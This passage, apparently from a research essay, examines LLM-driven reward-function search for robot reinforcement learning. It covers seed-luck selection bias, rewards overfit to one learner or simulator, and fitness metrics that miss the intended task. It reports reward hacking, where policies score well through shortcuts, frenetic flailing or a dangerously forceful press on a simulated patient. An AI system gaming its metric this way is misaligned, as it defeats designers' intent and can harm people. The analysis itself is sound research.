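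Giving every candidate the same number of runs is wasteful, though, since most are visibly bad after one. A search could train 60 candidates once and then give the top four another five runs each. By a rough calculation for the lower noise level, this lifts the true lead to about 0.20 for the same 80 runs. The winner's score would still be somewhat too high, because the extra runs helped to choose the winner.

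If the aim is only to report an unbiased score, the search can choose a winner from single runs, then train it again with new seeds and report only the new scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a second estimate independent of the first has no bias, whatever the first was used to select. For 16 candidates and five repeats, this takes 21 runs instead of 80. Retraining doesn't improve the choice (the true lead stays at 0.125), but it keeps people from believing the lead is 0.25.

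### Ten searches on one seed

The most direct evidence on seeds comes from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), which introduces LEARN-Opt, an unsupervised relative of Eureka. In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes its own performance measures from a description of the system and the task, and three evaluators produced this way vote on the best candidate. The paper compares LEARN-Opt with a version of Eureka on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a quadcopter near a target, making a four-legged "ant" run, making a humanoid run, and opening a cabinet with a Franka robot arm. A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, wrote the rewards for both methods.

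Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches per method and task, each with five rounds of eight candidates. Every training run in these searches used seed 42. They then trained on the final reward from each search five more times, once with seed 42 and four times with new seeds. They call the score on seed 42 *peak performance* and the average over the other four *generalization performance*. They scored each trained policy by averaging its results over 128 parallel copies of the environment with random starting conditions.

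Fixing the seed doesn't remove the noise. The ranking would be unaffected if a seed raised or lowered every reward's score by the same amount. But different rewards soon lead the learner down different paths, and the same random numbers then help one reward and hurt another. A fixed seed makes each reward's luck repeatable. Some of that luck may also carry over to revisions, because a revision of a reward that happened to suit seed 42 is also trained on seed 42.

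The table shows average scores over the ten searches for four of the tasks. The score on seed 42 is before the arrow, and the score on the unseen seeds is after it. The last column shows a variant of LEARN-Opt that ranks candidates by the predefined task metric, as Eureka does. The original reward comes with the simulator and is scored on the unseen seeds.

| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with metric |
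|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.46 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.28 → 5.55 | 6.27 → 5.30 | 8.12 → 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.14 → 3.99 | 4.93 → 4.46 | 5.33 → 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.16 |

Both versions of LEARN-Opt did worse on the unseen seeds in all four tasks, and on the cabinet they lost more than half of their score. The last column shows that results from seed 42 alone, the seed that guided the search, would have suggested an improvement over the hand-written rewards. On that seed, the average reward beat the original on the pole and every other task except the humanoid. On the other seeds, it beat the original on none of the five tasks, though the two were nearly equal on the ant.

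Replacing the metric with another judge doesn't seem to help. Standard LEARN-Opt never had access to the task metric, yet its scores fell by similar amounts. We should expect this because a lucky run produces better behaviour, and any competent judge that sees only that run will prefer it.

Eureka's results don't follow this pattern. Its rewards did slightly better on the unseen seeds for the ant and the cabinet, and clearly better for the pole, where the average squared error was 0.0050 on the unseen seeds and 0.0082 on seed 42. Cardenoso and Caarls call the contrast with LEARN-Opt surprising and suggest that LEARN-Opt may produce rewards that "overfit the optimization seed and do not generalize". The cabinet result has a simpler explanation, since nearly all of Eureka's rewards failed there and left few lucky runs to select. On the ant, the ten searches varied so much (a standard deviation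 above 2) that a difference of 0.27 isn't meaningful.

The pole result is harder to explain. Perhaps 42 is a bad seed for that task. The comparison can't rule this out for any task, because the results table has no score for the original reward on seed 42, which would have shown whether that seed is easy or hard. So the gaps in the table mix selection bias with the difficulty of one seed. I still expect that selection explains much of the gap for LEARN-Opt, since the gap has the same direction in all four tasks, but repeating the search under several optimization seeds would be a better test.

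### When the unseen seeds do the choosing

Cardenoso and Caarls also report the best of the ten rewards for each task, and find that LEARN-Opt then beats the original reward on three of the five tasks. But the "best" reward is the one with the highest average on the four unseen seeds, so that average is no longer an independent test of it. The same formula applies to this choice among rewards, with n = 10 and a noise variance of $\sigma^2/4$.

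This matters much more on some tasks than on others. On the ant task, LEARN-Opt's best reward reached a speed of 8.07, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across the four seeds. The ten rewards' averages had a standard deviation of 2.50. The formula gives a negligible overstatement of about 0.03.

On the cabinet, the best reward kept the drawer open for 0.52 of the steps, compared with an average of 0.15 for all ten rewards. The standard deviation was 0.35 across the winner's seeds and 0.18 across the ten rewards. If the scores of all ten varied as much across seeds as the winner's, about 0.26 of its 0.37 lead would be luck. The true figure is probably lower, because rewards that fail under every seed vary little. The original reward scored 0.36, also with a standard deviation of 0.35. Cardenoso and Caarls describe the winner's lead over it as a clear advantage, but with four seeds each, a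 difference of 0.16 is well within chance.

They conclude that reward design is a high-variance problem and that designers need many searches to find a good candidate. The averages in the table support this. But with ten searches of 40 policies each, any of 400 policies could score well by luck, so the advice is only safe if designers retrain with the top-scoring reward on new seeds.

### Fresh runs and the best checkpoint

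Ma and colleagues took this precaution for Eureka's final reward. Its reported score is the average of five PPO training runs separate from the one that won the search, so the winner's lucky seed doesn't affect it. If they also used those scores to choose which of the five searches to report, a small bias would return, about 0.02 in the running example.

Each of the five runs still involves another selection, because its score is the best of ten checkpoints, or saved stages of the policy. A policy's performance varies during training, and so does any measurement of it. If F has levelled off and varies independently from checkpoint to checkpoint with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten will exceed the typical value by about 0.08 (1.54 × 0.05). The real figure is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints tend to resemble each other. Averaging over the five runs doesn't remove this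 bias, because taking the maximum inflates the score in every run.

Ma and colleagues took the maximum over the same number of checkpoints for every method, which makes the comparison with human-written rewards fairer. But taking the maximum still favors rewards with unstable training, because their results peak higher for the same average.

The BIRD benchmark pauses each training run at up to 20 evenly spaced points and records both F and the return under the candidate's own reward. Of the 30 design choices it tested, keeping the checkpoint where the candidate's own reward peaked, rather than the last one, helped most clearly. Scoring candidates by their maximum F over training, which is closer to Eureka's rule, brought no clear benefit.

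Picking a checkpoint by R still avoids a policy that deteriorated late in training, without searching for the highest F. Some bias can survive if R and F come from the same test episodes, because an easy set of starting positions will raise both, so the chosen checkpoint should be tested on new episodes before anyone reports its F. Picking by R also helps reveal when a policy exploits its reward at the expense of F. The checkpoint with the highest R will tend to show the exploitation, whereas the one with the highest F may come from before it began.

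BIRD also uses maxima when it compares wide and deep searches, scoring each candidate by its best checkpoint and each search by its best candidate. Its finding that one round of 80 candidates does as well as five rounds of 16 therefore depends on luck having inflated both scores by about the same amount.

### Keeping a lucky policy

Whether seed luck is a defect depends on what the designer wants to keep. Cardenoso and Caarls distinguish between searching for a reward and searching for a policy. A reward that other people will train on has to work under their seeds (and often with their learning algorithm, which is a larger change), so only its generalization performance counts. If the designer only wants one working controller, it doesn't matter if the reward fails under other seeds, because the network weights from the lucky run will keep performing as well as they do now, at least in the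 same environment.

But some of the luck may be in the test rather than the policy. Suppose a search trains 40 policies that would each succeed in 80% of attempts, and tests each one ten times. There is a 99% chance that at least one scores ten out of ten, even though it is no better than the rest. Training with more seeds can't detect this, because it produces different policies. The designer has to run the chosen policy on new episodes, which takes minutes, while retraining takes hours. If the policy does well enough on them, the designer can keep it.

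## Rewards that work with only one learner or simulator

Retraining a winning reward with new seeds removes the luck from its score, but the new policies are still trained with the same algorithm and settings in the same simulator. Part of the score can depend on that combination, and retraining with more seeds won't reveal this.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this *reward function overfitting*. They define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its settings, and an environment without its reward. Let $D_1$ be the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and D the wider range in which people might use it. If $\mathcal{A}_d(R)$ is the policy that training on R produces in context d, then $R_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ when some other reward $R_2$ satisfies

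$$\mathbb{E}_{d \in D_1}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_d(R_1))\big] > \mathbb{E}_{d \in D_1}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_d(R_2))\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_d(R_1))\big] < \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_d(R_2))\big]$$

In words, $R_1$ beats $R_2$ in the contexts used for design but loses to it over the wider range. The definition is adapted from supervised learning and replaces hypotheses with rewards, and training and test data with learning contexts. Whether a reward counts as overfit depends on the choice of D. For example, a reward might work with PPO under any reasonable settings but fail with every other algorithm.

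The expectations average over seeds, which separates overfitting from seed luck. In the model used for luck, each candidate had an expected score $\mu_i$ in the context of the search. That score can be split further:

$$\hat F_i = \bar\mu_i + c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\bar\mu_i$ is the candidate's average over all contexts, $c_i$ is what it gains or loses in this one, and $\varepsilon_i$ is seed noise. The argmax favours high values of all three. If each has a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 16 candidates measures about 0.31 above average, and each term contributes a third of that lead. The lead falls to 0.20 after retraining with new seeds, and to 0.10 if the learner is changed as well.

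### 5,196 rewards in a gridworld

Booth and colleagues used the hungry-and-thirsty grid of Singh and colleagues, with episodes of 200 steps, to find out how large the context term can be. F still counts the steps without hunger, and a reward is still four numbers, one per combination of hunger and thirst, each with nine possible values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously encourage the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each remaining reward for 2,000 episodes, under three discount factors and two learning rates, ten times per setting.

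A smaller experiment used 107 rewards written by human experts to compare Q-learning with three deep-learning methods: PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly, and DDQN, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network.

They tested three hypotheses:

- **A reward that is effective in one context can be ineffective in another.** Every comparison produced examples. One reward earned between 87,000 and 102,000 hunger-free steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99. These ranges come from 1,000 additional runs, so seed luck can't explain the difference.
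- **The best reward in one context can be suboptimal in another.** The best reward differed between every pair of settings, and in five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, for which the plain task metric was the best reward.
- **The rankings of rewards in different contexts are uncorrelated.** The table shows the results, measured by Kendall's τ. It is 1 if two learners put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

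| Learners compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
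| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

These figures are very low. If scores were normally distributed, a τ of 0.12 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of 0.19, and a winner chosen under one discount factor would keep only about a fifth of its lead under the other.

A search like Eureka's may be less fragile than this, for several reasons. Averages over ten runs are still noisy, which lowers any correlation. If many of the rewards fail under both learners, their order is arbitrary, but this would matter little to a search, which uses only the top of the ranking. Booth and colleagues also counted hunger-free steps over the whole of training, so a slow start lowered a reward's score, which wouldn't happen if F scored only the finished policy. With only 107 rewards, the p-values for the algorithms imply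 a margin of about 0.15 either way, so modest positive correlations remain possible.

However, the top-ranked rewards differ between contexts. In 16 of 18 follow-up tests, the best reward for one context significantly outperformed a reward from another context's top three, but statistical significance doesn't show how much a designer would lose by using the wrong reward.

The discount factor and the learning rate probably matter for different reasons. The discount factor is part of what the agent maximizes, so changing it can change which policy is best. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, while at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. The learning rate affects only how the agent searches for the best policy. Booth and colleagues give the intuitive example that large rewards combined with a high learning rate might keep training from converging in time.

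One of their examples shows that a gap between learners can come from both luck and how well the reward suits each learner. A reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, one of the largest gaps in the experiment. When they ran this pair another 30 times, the midpoints of the resulting intervals were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but choosing the pair for its large gap had made it look nearly twice as big.

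### Thirty experts

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to solve the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and all but one participant added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric.

Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) were counted as overfitting their reward to a learner. An expert counted as overfitting if a reward they had discarded beat their final choice by 20,000 hunger-free steps under PPO, A2C or DDQN with standard settings. This test is lenient, because 20,000 is only 2% of the million training steps, and trying several discarded rewards under three algorithms gives many chances to pass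 the threshold. The test also leaves out the expert's own algorithm, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better with that algorithm, as the formal definition requires. Some cases were extreme, though. One expert discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

Each expert's reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward without any learning and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the plain metric. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 16 experts (53%) failed to encode the task. One reward, for instance, gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent still maximized this reward by going to eat when food was close by, but when food was far away it did so by staying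 hungry.

The usual cause was that experts scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own, which 83% of them described doing. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

### From people to an automated loop

The gridworld experiment applies fairly directly to automated search, because people played no part in ranking the 5,196 rewards. An outer loop that trains a learner on each candidate and keeps the highest scorer would return the top reward from one such ranking, and which reward comes top depends on the learner. The size of the effect remains uncertain for robots with dozens of joints. It could be larger, because a reward program has far more constants to fit to a learner than the four numbers in a gridworld reward. It could also be smaller, because a language model may write rewards in a style that works with most learners.

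Applying the human study to automated search requires more inference. An automated loop compares 80 candidates where a person compares four, so it selects more strongly for both quality and fit to the particular learner or simulator. It should catch rewards that fail outright better than the experts did, since a policy that never leaves the water scores badly on F and its reward is not selected. But it can catch these failures only in the layouts it includes, so a search over easy layouts could have returned many of the rewards that failed when the food was far away.

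For each task in Eureka, $D_1$ has one member. Ma and colleagues used the same PPO implementation and settings for the final tests as for the search, so their five new training runs do not change the context term.

It is unclear whether using the same PPO settings for both favors Eureka's rewards over human-written ones. The settings had been tuned to make the human-written rewards work well, which gives those rewards an advantage, but Eureka's search also kept the rewards that worked with those settings. Only a test with a different learner could show which rewards depend more on this one. Eureka's win on 83% of tasks therefore applies to rewards paired with that PPO.

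Two papers also hold the learner fixed. *MLREF* (2026), a search that reuses parts of earlier rewards, follows Eureka's PPO configuration for its final test, with five seeds. It trains for 20,000 epochs in the test, up from 3,000 during the search, which checks that the winning reward does more than speed up early learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses the same PPO trainer for the methods in one of its main comparisons. Using the same trainer makes the comparison between search methods fair, but it doesn't test whether the resulting rewards would work with another trainer.

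### A tool for one learner

A defender of these searches can reply that a reward should suit its learner. This idea is central to the theory of Singh and colleagues, in which the reward that produces the fittest agent depends on the agent's limitations. On this view, a high $c_i$ is as useful as a high $\bar\mu_i$, and a company that will only ever train its robot with one version of PPO has no reason to care how the reward performs with A2C.

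A reward that works with only one learner is good enough as long as that learner stays the same, but in several common situations it changes. Researchers publish reward code, and other people train on it with their own algorithms. Engineers often settle on a reward first and tune the network and learning rate afterwards, which Booth and colleagues suspect works less well than searching over the reward and these settings together. Researchers also use existing rewards to compare algorithms. If they remove a component of an algorithm and performance drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may just have been fitted to the version that had it.

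Even with the same algorithm and settings, the learner changes as it trains, and the reward that works best for it can change too. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the cabinet-opening task by copying the learner at several points during training, training each copy briefly under a different reward, and comparing the copies on a common task metric. Early on, the ranking of rewards was unstable or favoured one with many intermediate hints. Later, a reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first.

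Training on the later winner from the start gave a peak score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022, averaged over eight seeds. A short warm-up on the hint-heavy reward before switching raised the peak to 0.389 and the final score to 0.163, but doubling the warm-up removed most of the gain in peak score. The same short warm-up also helped with two groups of rewards written by language models, raising the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 in one and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the other. Results varied a lot between seeds, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that any schedule is best in general. Still, a search that trains every candidate from scratch picks a reward that suits an untrained policy, which may be the wrong one for improving a policy that already works.

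Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learner. Eureka already does this, with F as part of the problem and R as the learner's setting. The risk is that someone will separate R from its learner and treat it as a description of the task.

### What a reward says about untested situations

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply a similar idea to environments. They argue that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, not as a definition of the goal. In their example, a robot has to reach a target while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. The designer's test maps contain no lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive through any lava it meets in a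 new place.

Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the training environment. For rewards that are weighted sums of features φ, with written weights $\tilde w$ and intended weights $w^*$, this becomes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

where ξ is the path the robot takes in the training environment $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$, and β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns this into a distribution over what the designer might have meant. Weights that would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps remain equally plausible, apart from any prior preference. On a map without lava, the weight on lava could be anything, so a cautious planner that knows this goes around it.

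The assumption describes an outer loop even better than it describes a person, because the search chooses rewards by how well their policies do in one environment. Any part of the code that made no difference to F there has survived by accident, or because the language model tends to write it. The winning program may contain a line about steep slopes, but if the simulated terrain was flat, the search never tested that line. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their inference for a human's reward with simple features, and applying it to free-form code would be much harder, but the warning about reading too much into an untested term still applies.

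### From simulator to robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) moved from simulation to hardware with a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which had to walk forward at 2 metres per second. It used Eureka's search and added a safety instruction to the prompt: keep movement steady and smooth, the torso upright at a given height, and the joints within their limits. F measured only how close the robot's speed was to the target. The table compares the resulting reward with one from a search without the instruction.

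| Search | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| With safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

In simulation, the reward generated without the instruction produced a gait that dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. When the policy was run on the real robot, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. The comparison covers only one final reward per condition, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it closely matches the definition of overfitting because the reward that won in the simulator failed on the robot.

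F would also have picked the wrong one. DrEureka's metric adds up $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the steps of an episode, where v is the speed. At the average speeds in the table, this is 0.89 per step for the reward that failed on the robot and 0.70 for the one that walked. If both had been candidates in the same search, the argmax would have discarded the one that worked. Ma and colleagues give the general reason: a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours rewards without safety terms. (F also says nothing about gait, which is a fault in the metric as well as in the simulator.)

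The safety instruction changes what the language model proposes but not the filter. The resulting code may also be harder to exploit. Without the instruction, the search produced a reward that added its terms, so a policy could give up some smoothness for speed. The reward produced with the instruction multiplied its speed term by terms for height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so going over a joint limit made the whole product zero at any speed.

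Ma and colleagues then trained new policies with *domain randomization*, which varies friction, mass, motor strength and other physical properties so that the policy can't rely on exact values. A language model chose the ranges, guided by tests of where the first policy still worked. Across 16 sets of ranges, the robot's average speed rose to 1.66, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed reward and randomization. The randomization exposed the policy to more varied environments, but the search had already selected the reward using only the standard simulator.

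A reward can depend on a simulator partly through its numerical weights. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty weights in a humanoid's reward during training to make its movements smoother. It tunes the reward against one simulator, MuJoCo, rather than searching over reward code. In MuJoCo, it reduced joint acceleration by 26 to 32% compared with plain PPO and two language-model methods, including Eureka, though its episodes were shorter. The improvement did not carry over to another simulator, IsaacLab, or to a different humanoid, the Unitree G1, even with the smoothness term rescaled.

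They trace much of the problem to how simulators calculate motion. In MuJoCo alone, changing the length of the time step changed the measured joint acceleration nearly fivefold. A penalty weight that balances the other terms at one time step can therefore be far too strong or too weak at another, even if the reward code is unchanged.

### A shortcut the search never saw

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tests a reward found by search on a new task and on an altered version of an old one. Metoyer registered the main tests publicly before running the search. The tasks are small gridworlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward consists of 12 numbers that determine how much the agent earns, on top of the task reward, for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or operating a door or box. An optimizer tried 120 candidates, using each to train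 PPO agents on two tasks with three seeds per task.

The winning reward transferred only partly to a third task. Its average success rate over training was 0.46, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.77 for a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand with events specific to that task. On one of the two search tasks, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, the winning reward did better, at 0.35 compared with 0.07.

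Agents earn the reward by reducing a group of internal "needs". In the altered version, an action that normally does nothing could alone set all of these needs to zero. Metoyer retrained agents from scratch with 20 new seeds, and average success fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The agents collected nearly all the extra reward available in an episode without learning the task. Agents with no extra reward had reached 0.29 on that task, although with different seeds.

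F measured success correctly, so the search would have rejected this reward if the shortcut had existed then. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable shortcuts to the search environment and using tasks that differ more in structure. Adding shortcuts only protects against those that somebody has thought of.

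## When the metric misses what was intended

The metric in Metoyer's search was correct. When a metric is wrong, unwanted behaviour can raise the score, and the search keeps the reward that produced that behaviour.

Let V(π) stand for how well a policy π does what the designer intended, on the same scale as F. The *metric gap* is

$$G(\pi) = F(\pi) - V(\pi)$$

Usually no program can compute V, since otherwise the designer would have used it as F. The gap can also be negative, when F scores a policy lower than V does. For example, Eureka's cabinet metric gives no credit to a policy that opens the door to 0.38, just short of the threshold. Selection favours policies with a positive gap over policies like this one.

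In the model used earlier for seeds and learners, each candidate had an average score $\bar\mu_i$ over all learning contexts. That average now splits into the intended part and the gap:

$$\hat F_i = v_i + g_i + c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If all four terms have a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 16 candidates scores about 0.35 above average. Retraining with new seeds removes a quarter of that lead, and changing the learner removes another quarter. About 0.18 remains, and half of that still comes from the gap between the metric and what was intended.

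### Exploiting the reward or the metric

A policy can fail at the task yet still collect plenty of reward or score well on F. Because the search selects reward code by F, it rejects code that produces high reward but a low F score, and favors code whose policy scores well on F without doing the task.

| Failure | R | F | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits the reward | High | Low | Discards the reward |
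| The policy exploits the metric | Usually high | High | Keeps the reward and builds on it |

Rewards that a policy can exploit seem to be common among the candidates. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with a DeepSeek model on the 20 two-handed tasks from Eureka's original tests. For 10.4% of the reward functions Eureka generated, the policy reached high reward while failing the task, compared with 4.7% for URDP, a related search method. Another 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions provided so little learning signal that reward and success both stayed near zero. These percentages are rough, because Yang and colleagues don't state what counted as high reward or how many reward functions they examined.

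At a rate of 10.4%, a round of 16 candidates contains one or two exploitable rewards on average. They do little harm if another candidate completes the task, because that candidate outranks them on F. If none does, all the success rates tie at zero and the argmax may pick an exploitable reward.

The 10.4% figure covers every reward the search generated, including the ones it discarded, so it doesn't show how often the final reward had this fault. It also can't include policies that exploited the success rate itself, because the count used the success rate to identify failures and those policies would have counted as successes.

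The same behaviour can fall into either row of the table, as one of their examples shows. A reward function for opening a pair of scissors gave points for every moment that they were open, so the policy held them slightly open to keep collecting points. Eureka's metric for this task registers a success only when the joint passes a set position, so the policy failed, but it would have scored perfectly with a looser threshold.

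### What Eureka's metrics leave out

Ma and colleagues print the fitness metric for each of their 29 tasks next to the description given to the language model. On several tasks, the metric covers only part of the description.

| Task | Description | Fitness metric | Behaviour that would also score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour the water into the bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding the spout there without pouring |
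| BottleCap | Open a bottle with two hands so that the cap does not fall | 1 if a distance, presumably from cap to bottle, exceeds 0.03 | Knocking the cap onto the floor |
| SwingCup | Hold and swing a cup with both hands | 1 if the cup is within 0.785 radians (45°) of the target rotation | Turning the cup with one hand |
| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | 1 if both arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does | Ignoring the right block, for half the score |
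| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Progress towards the target per step | Any movement that covers ground |

The kettle task has the widest gap between description and metric. According to the description, the simulation represents water with many small balls, but the metric doesn't count how many end up in the bucket. Pouring therefore scores the same as holding the spout in place without pouring. GPT-4 had the description, so it may well have written a reward term for tipping the kettle, but that term wouldn't have raised the candidate's score under F unless it also brought the spout closer.

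The search can select behaviour that skips part of a task even if that behaviour has no higher maximum score. If a policy that pours and a policy that only hovers could both reach 100% with enough training, the search will tend to select the hovering one because it is easier to learn in the time available.

The humanoid metric does not measure gait or posture. Ma and colleagues recognize that some behaviors may be hard to express as a fitness function, and give "running with natural gait" as an example.

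Under these definitions, a policy could succeed without doing the intended task, but the definitions don't show that any policy did. The physics may prevent this in some cases. Knocking a cap off could be harder than unscrewing it, and a kettle that reaches the right spot may often spill its balls into the bucket anyway. Counting the balls in the bucket at the end of each successful episode would settle the question for the kettle. A stricter metric is also possible in some cases. BlockStack's metric requires both blocks to be near their goals and adds a condition on height.

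### High scores for strange movement

The best evidence that policies use such gaps comes from a small rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies, chosen to cover a range of scores on each of 22 tasks. They rated *completion*, whether the policy achieved the task, on a five-point scale. For most clips they also rated *naturalness*, whether it did so in the way they expected. They didn't know which search method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

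The clips included 67 policies from HumanoidBench, a suite in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. For walking, the suite's reference reward multiplies terms for an upright, standing posture by terms for speed (up to 1 metre per second) and low effort. Nine of the 67 earned more than 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The paper describes their movement as frenetic flailing.

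Reinforcement learning often finds odd ways of moving, so the learner could have been the problem. To check this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. Rocking in place presumably earns credit for speed on each forward swing. The supervised searches in BIRD used this reference reward as F on HumanoidBench, so a candidate that produced hopping while facing backwards would have ranked near the top.

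The most worrying example comes from Assistax, the assistive-care suite. A policy trained to scratch a patient's itch also passed 75% on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it is totaled over a 1,000-step episode, so one dangerous moment can have little effect on the result. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

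Across the study, raters scored 75 clips high for completion and 11 of those (15%) low for naturalness. This suggests that most policies that clearly finish their task do so in an acceptable way, but a noticeable minority don't. The 11 clips aren't a count of exploited metrics, because completion here means the raters' score rather than F.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites the nine humanoid policies as evidence that high fitness can come from unintended behaviour. The finding supports that claim, but it doesn't show that selection made the behaviour worse. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench clips, 70 were the lowest possible, so policies with low fitness looked unnatural too. If naturalness were unrelated to fitness, nine policies drawn at random would all get the lowest rating about 69% of the time. The nine also come from a pool that combines methods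 that ranked candidates by the reference reward with others that used a vision-language model's judgement.

To show that selection widens the gap, a study would have to compare strong and weak selection on the same task. The search already trains the necessary policies. Researchers could film all 40, have people rate them without seeing the scores, and then find the top-scoring policy in random subsets of 4 and 16 and in the full set. If selection widens the gap, the difference between the winner's score and its rating should grow with the number of policies compared. BIRD's prediction that stronger search methods will widen the gap remains a hypothesis until someone runs a test like this.

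The nearest comparison is in *RDA* (2026), which introduced the video-judging search of the same name. It reports both a success rate, taken from the benchmark's indicator, and an alignment rate, which measures whether the policy behaves as the written instruction describes. On HumanoidBench, RDA and Eureka had comparable success rates, but RDA had a higher alignment rate. On ManiSkill, a suite of shorter manipulation tasks, both methods did well on both measures.

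The HumanoidBench result suggests that policies with similar values of F can differ in how well they follow the instruction, and that the choice of judge may affect which policies a search returns. But the result can't isolate the effect of selection, because RDA also gives the language model different feedback than Eureka does and starts training from earlier policies, and because the RDA team wrote the instructions.

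### Why new seeds don't help

Training new policies on the winning reward with different seeds corrects for a lucky score by giving a more precise estimate of the expected F, but it doesn't close the gap between F and the intended task. If the reward reliably teaches a robot to hold the spout over the bucket without pouring, most of the new policies will do the same, and F will score them as successes too.

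Retraining with new seeds helps when training finds the exploit only by chance. If only one run in five finds it, the average over new runs will be lower than the score that got the reward selected. Rewards that consistently produce the exploit will still pass this check.

Averaging several seeds *during* the search can make the gap larger. Suppose the intended part, the gap and the seed noise each have a standard deviation of 0.10, ignoring the learner. The winner of 16 candidates then has an expected gap about 0.10 above average with one seed per candidate, and about 0.12 above with five, because averaging reduces the noise in selection. The intended part rises by the same amount, so the extra seeds are still worth having.

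### When selection widens the gap

The covariance formula for a single round of selection, applied to the gap, implies that selection widens the gap whenever candidates with larger gaps tend to rank higher. They usually do, because the gap is part of the score that determines rank. If all candidates have the same gap, selection doesn't change it. If they all do equally badly at what was intended, any increase in score from selection comes entirely from a wider gap.

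Widening the gap isn't always harmful, since the intended behaviour may improve at the same time. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them. The regressional and extremal forms matter most for a reward search, and they lead to different outcomes.

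**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player. In a reward search, the selection-bias formula describes this case if the gap between metric and goal replaces seed noise. If the gap varies as much as real performance does, half of the winner's lead is real and the rest comes from the gap, regardless of the number of candidates. A larger search widens the gap but is still better than a smaller one, because it also brings more real improvement.

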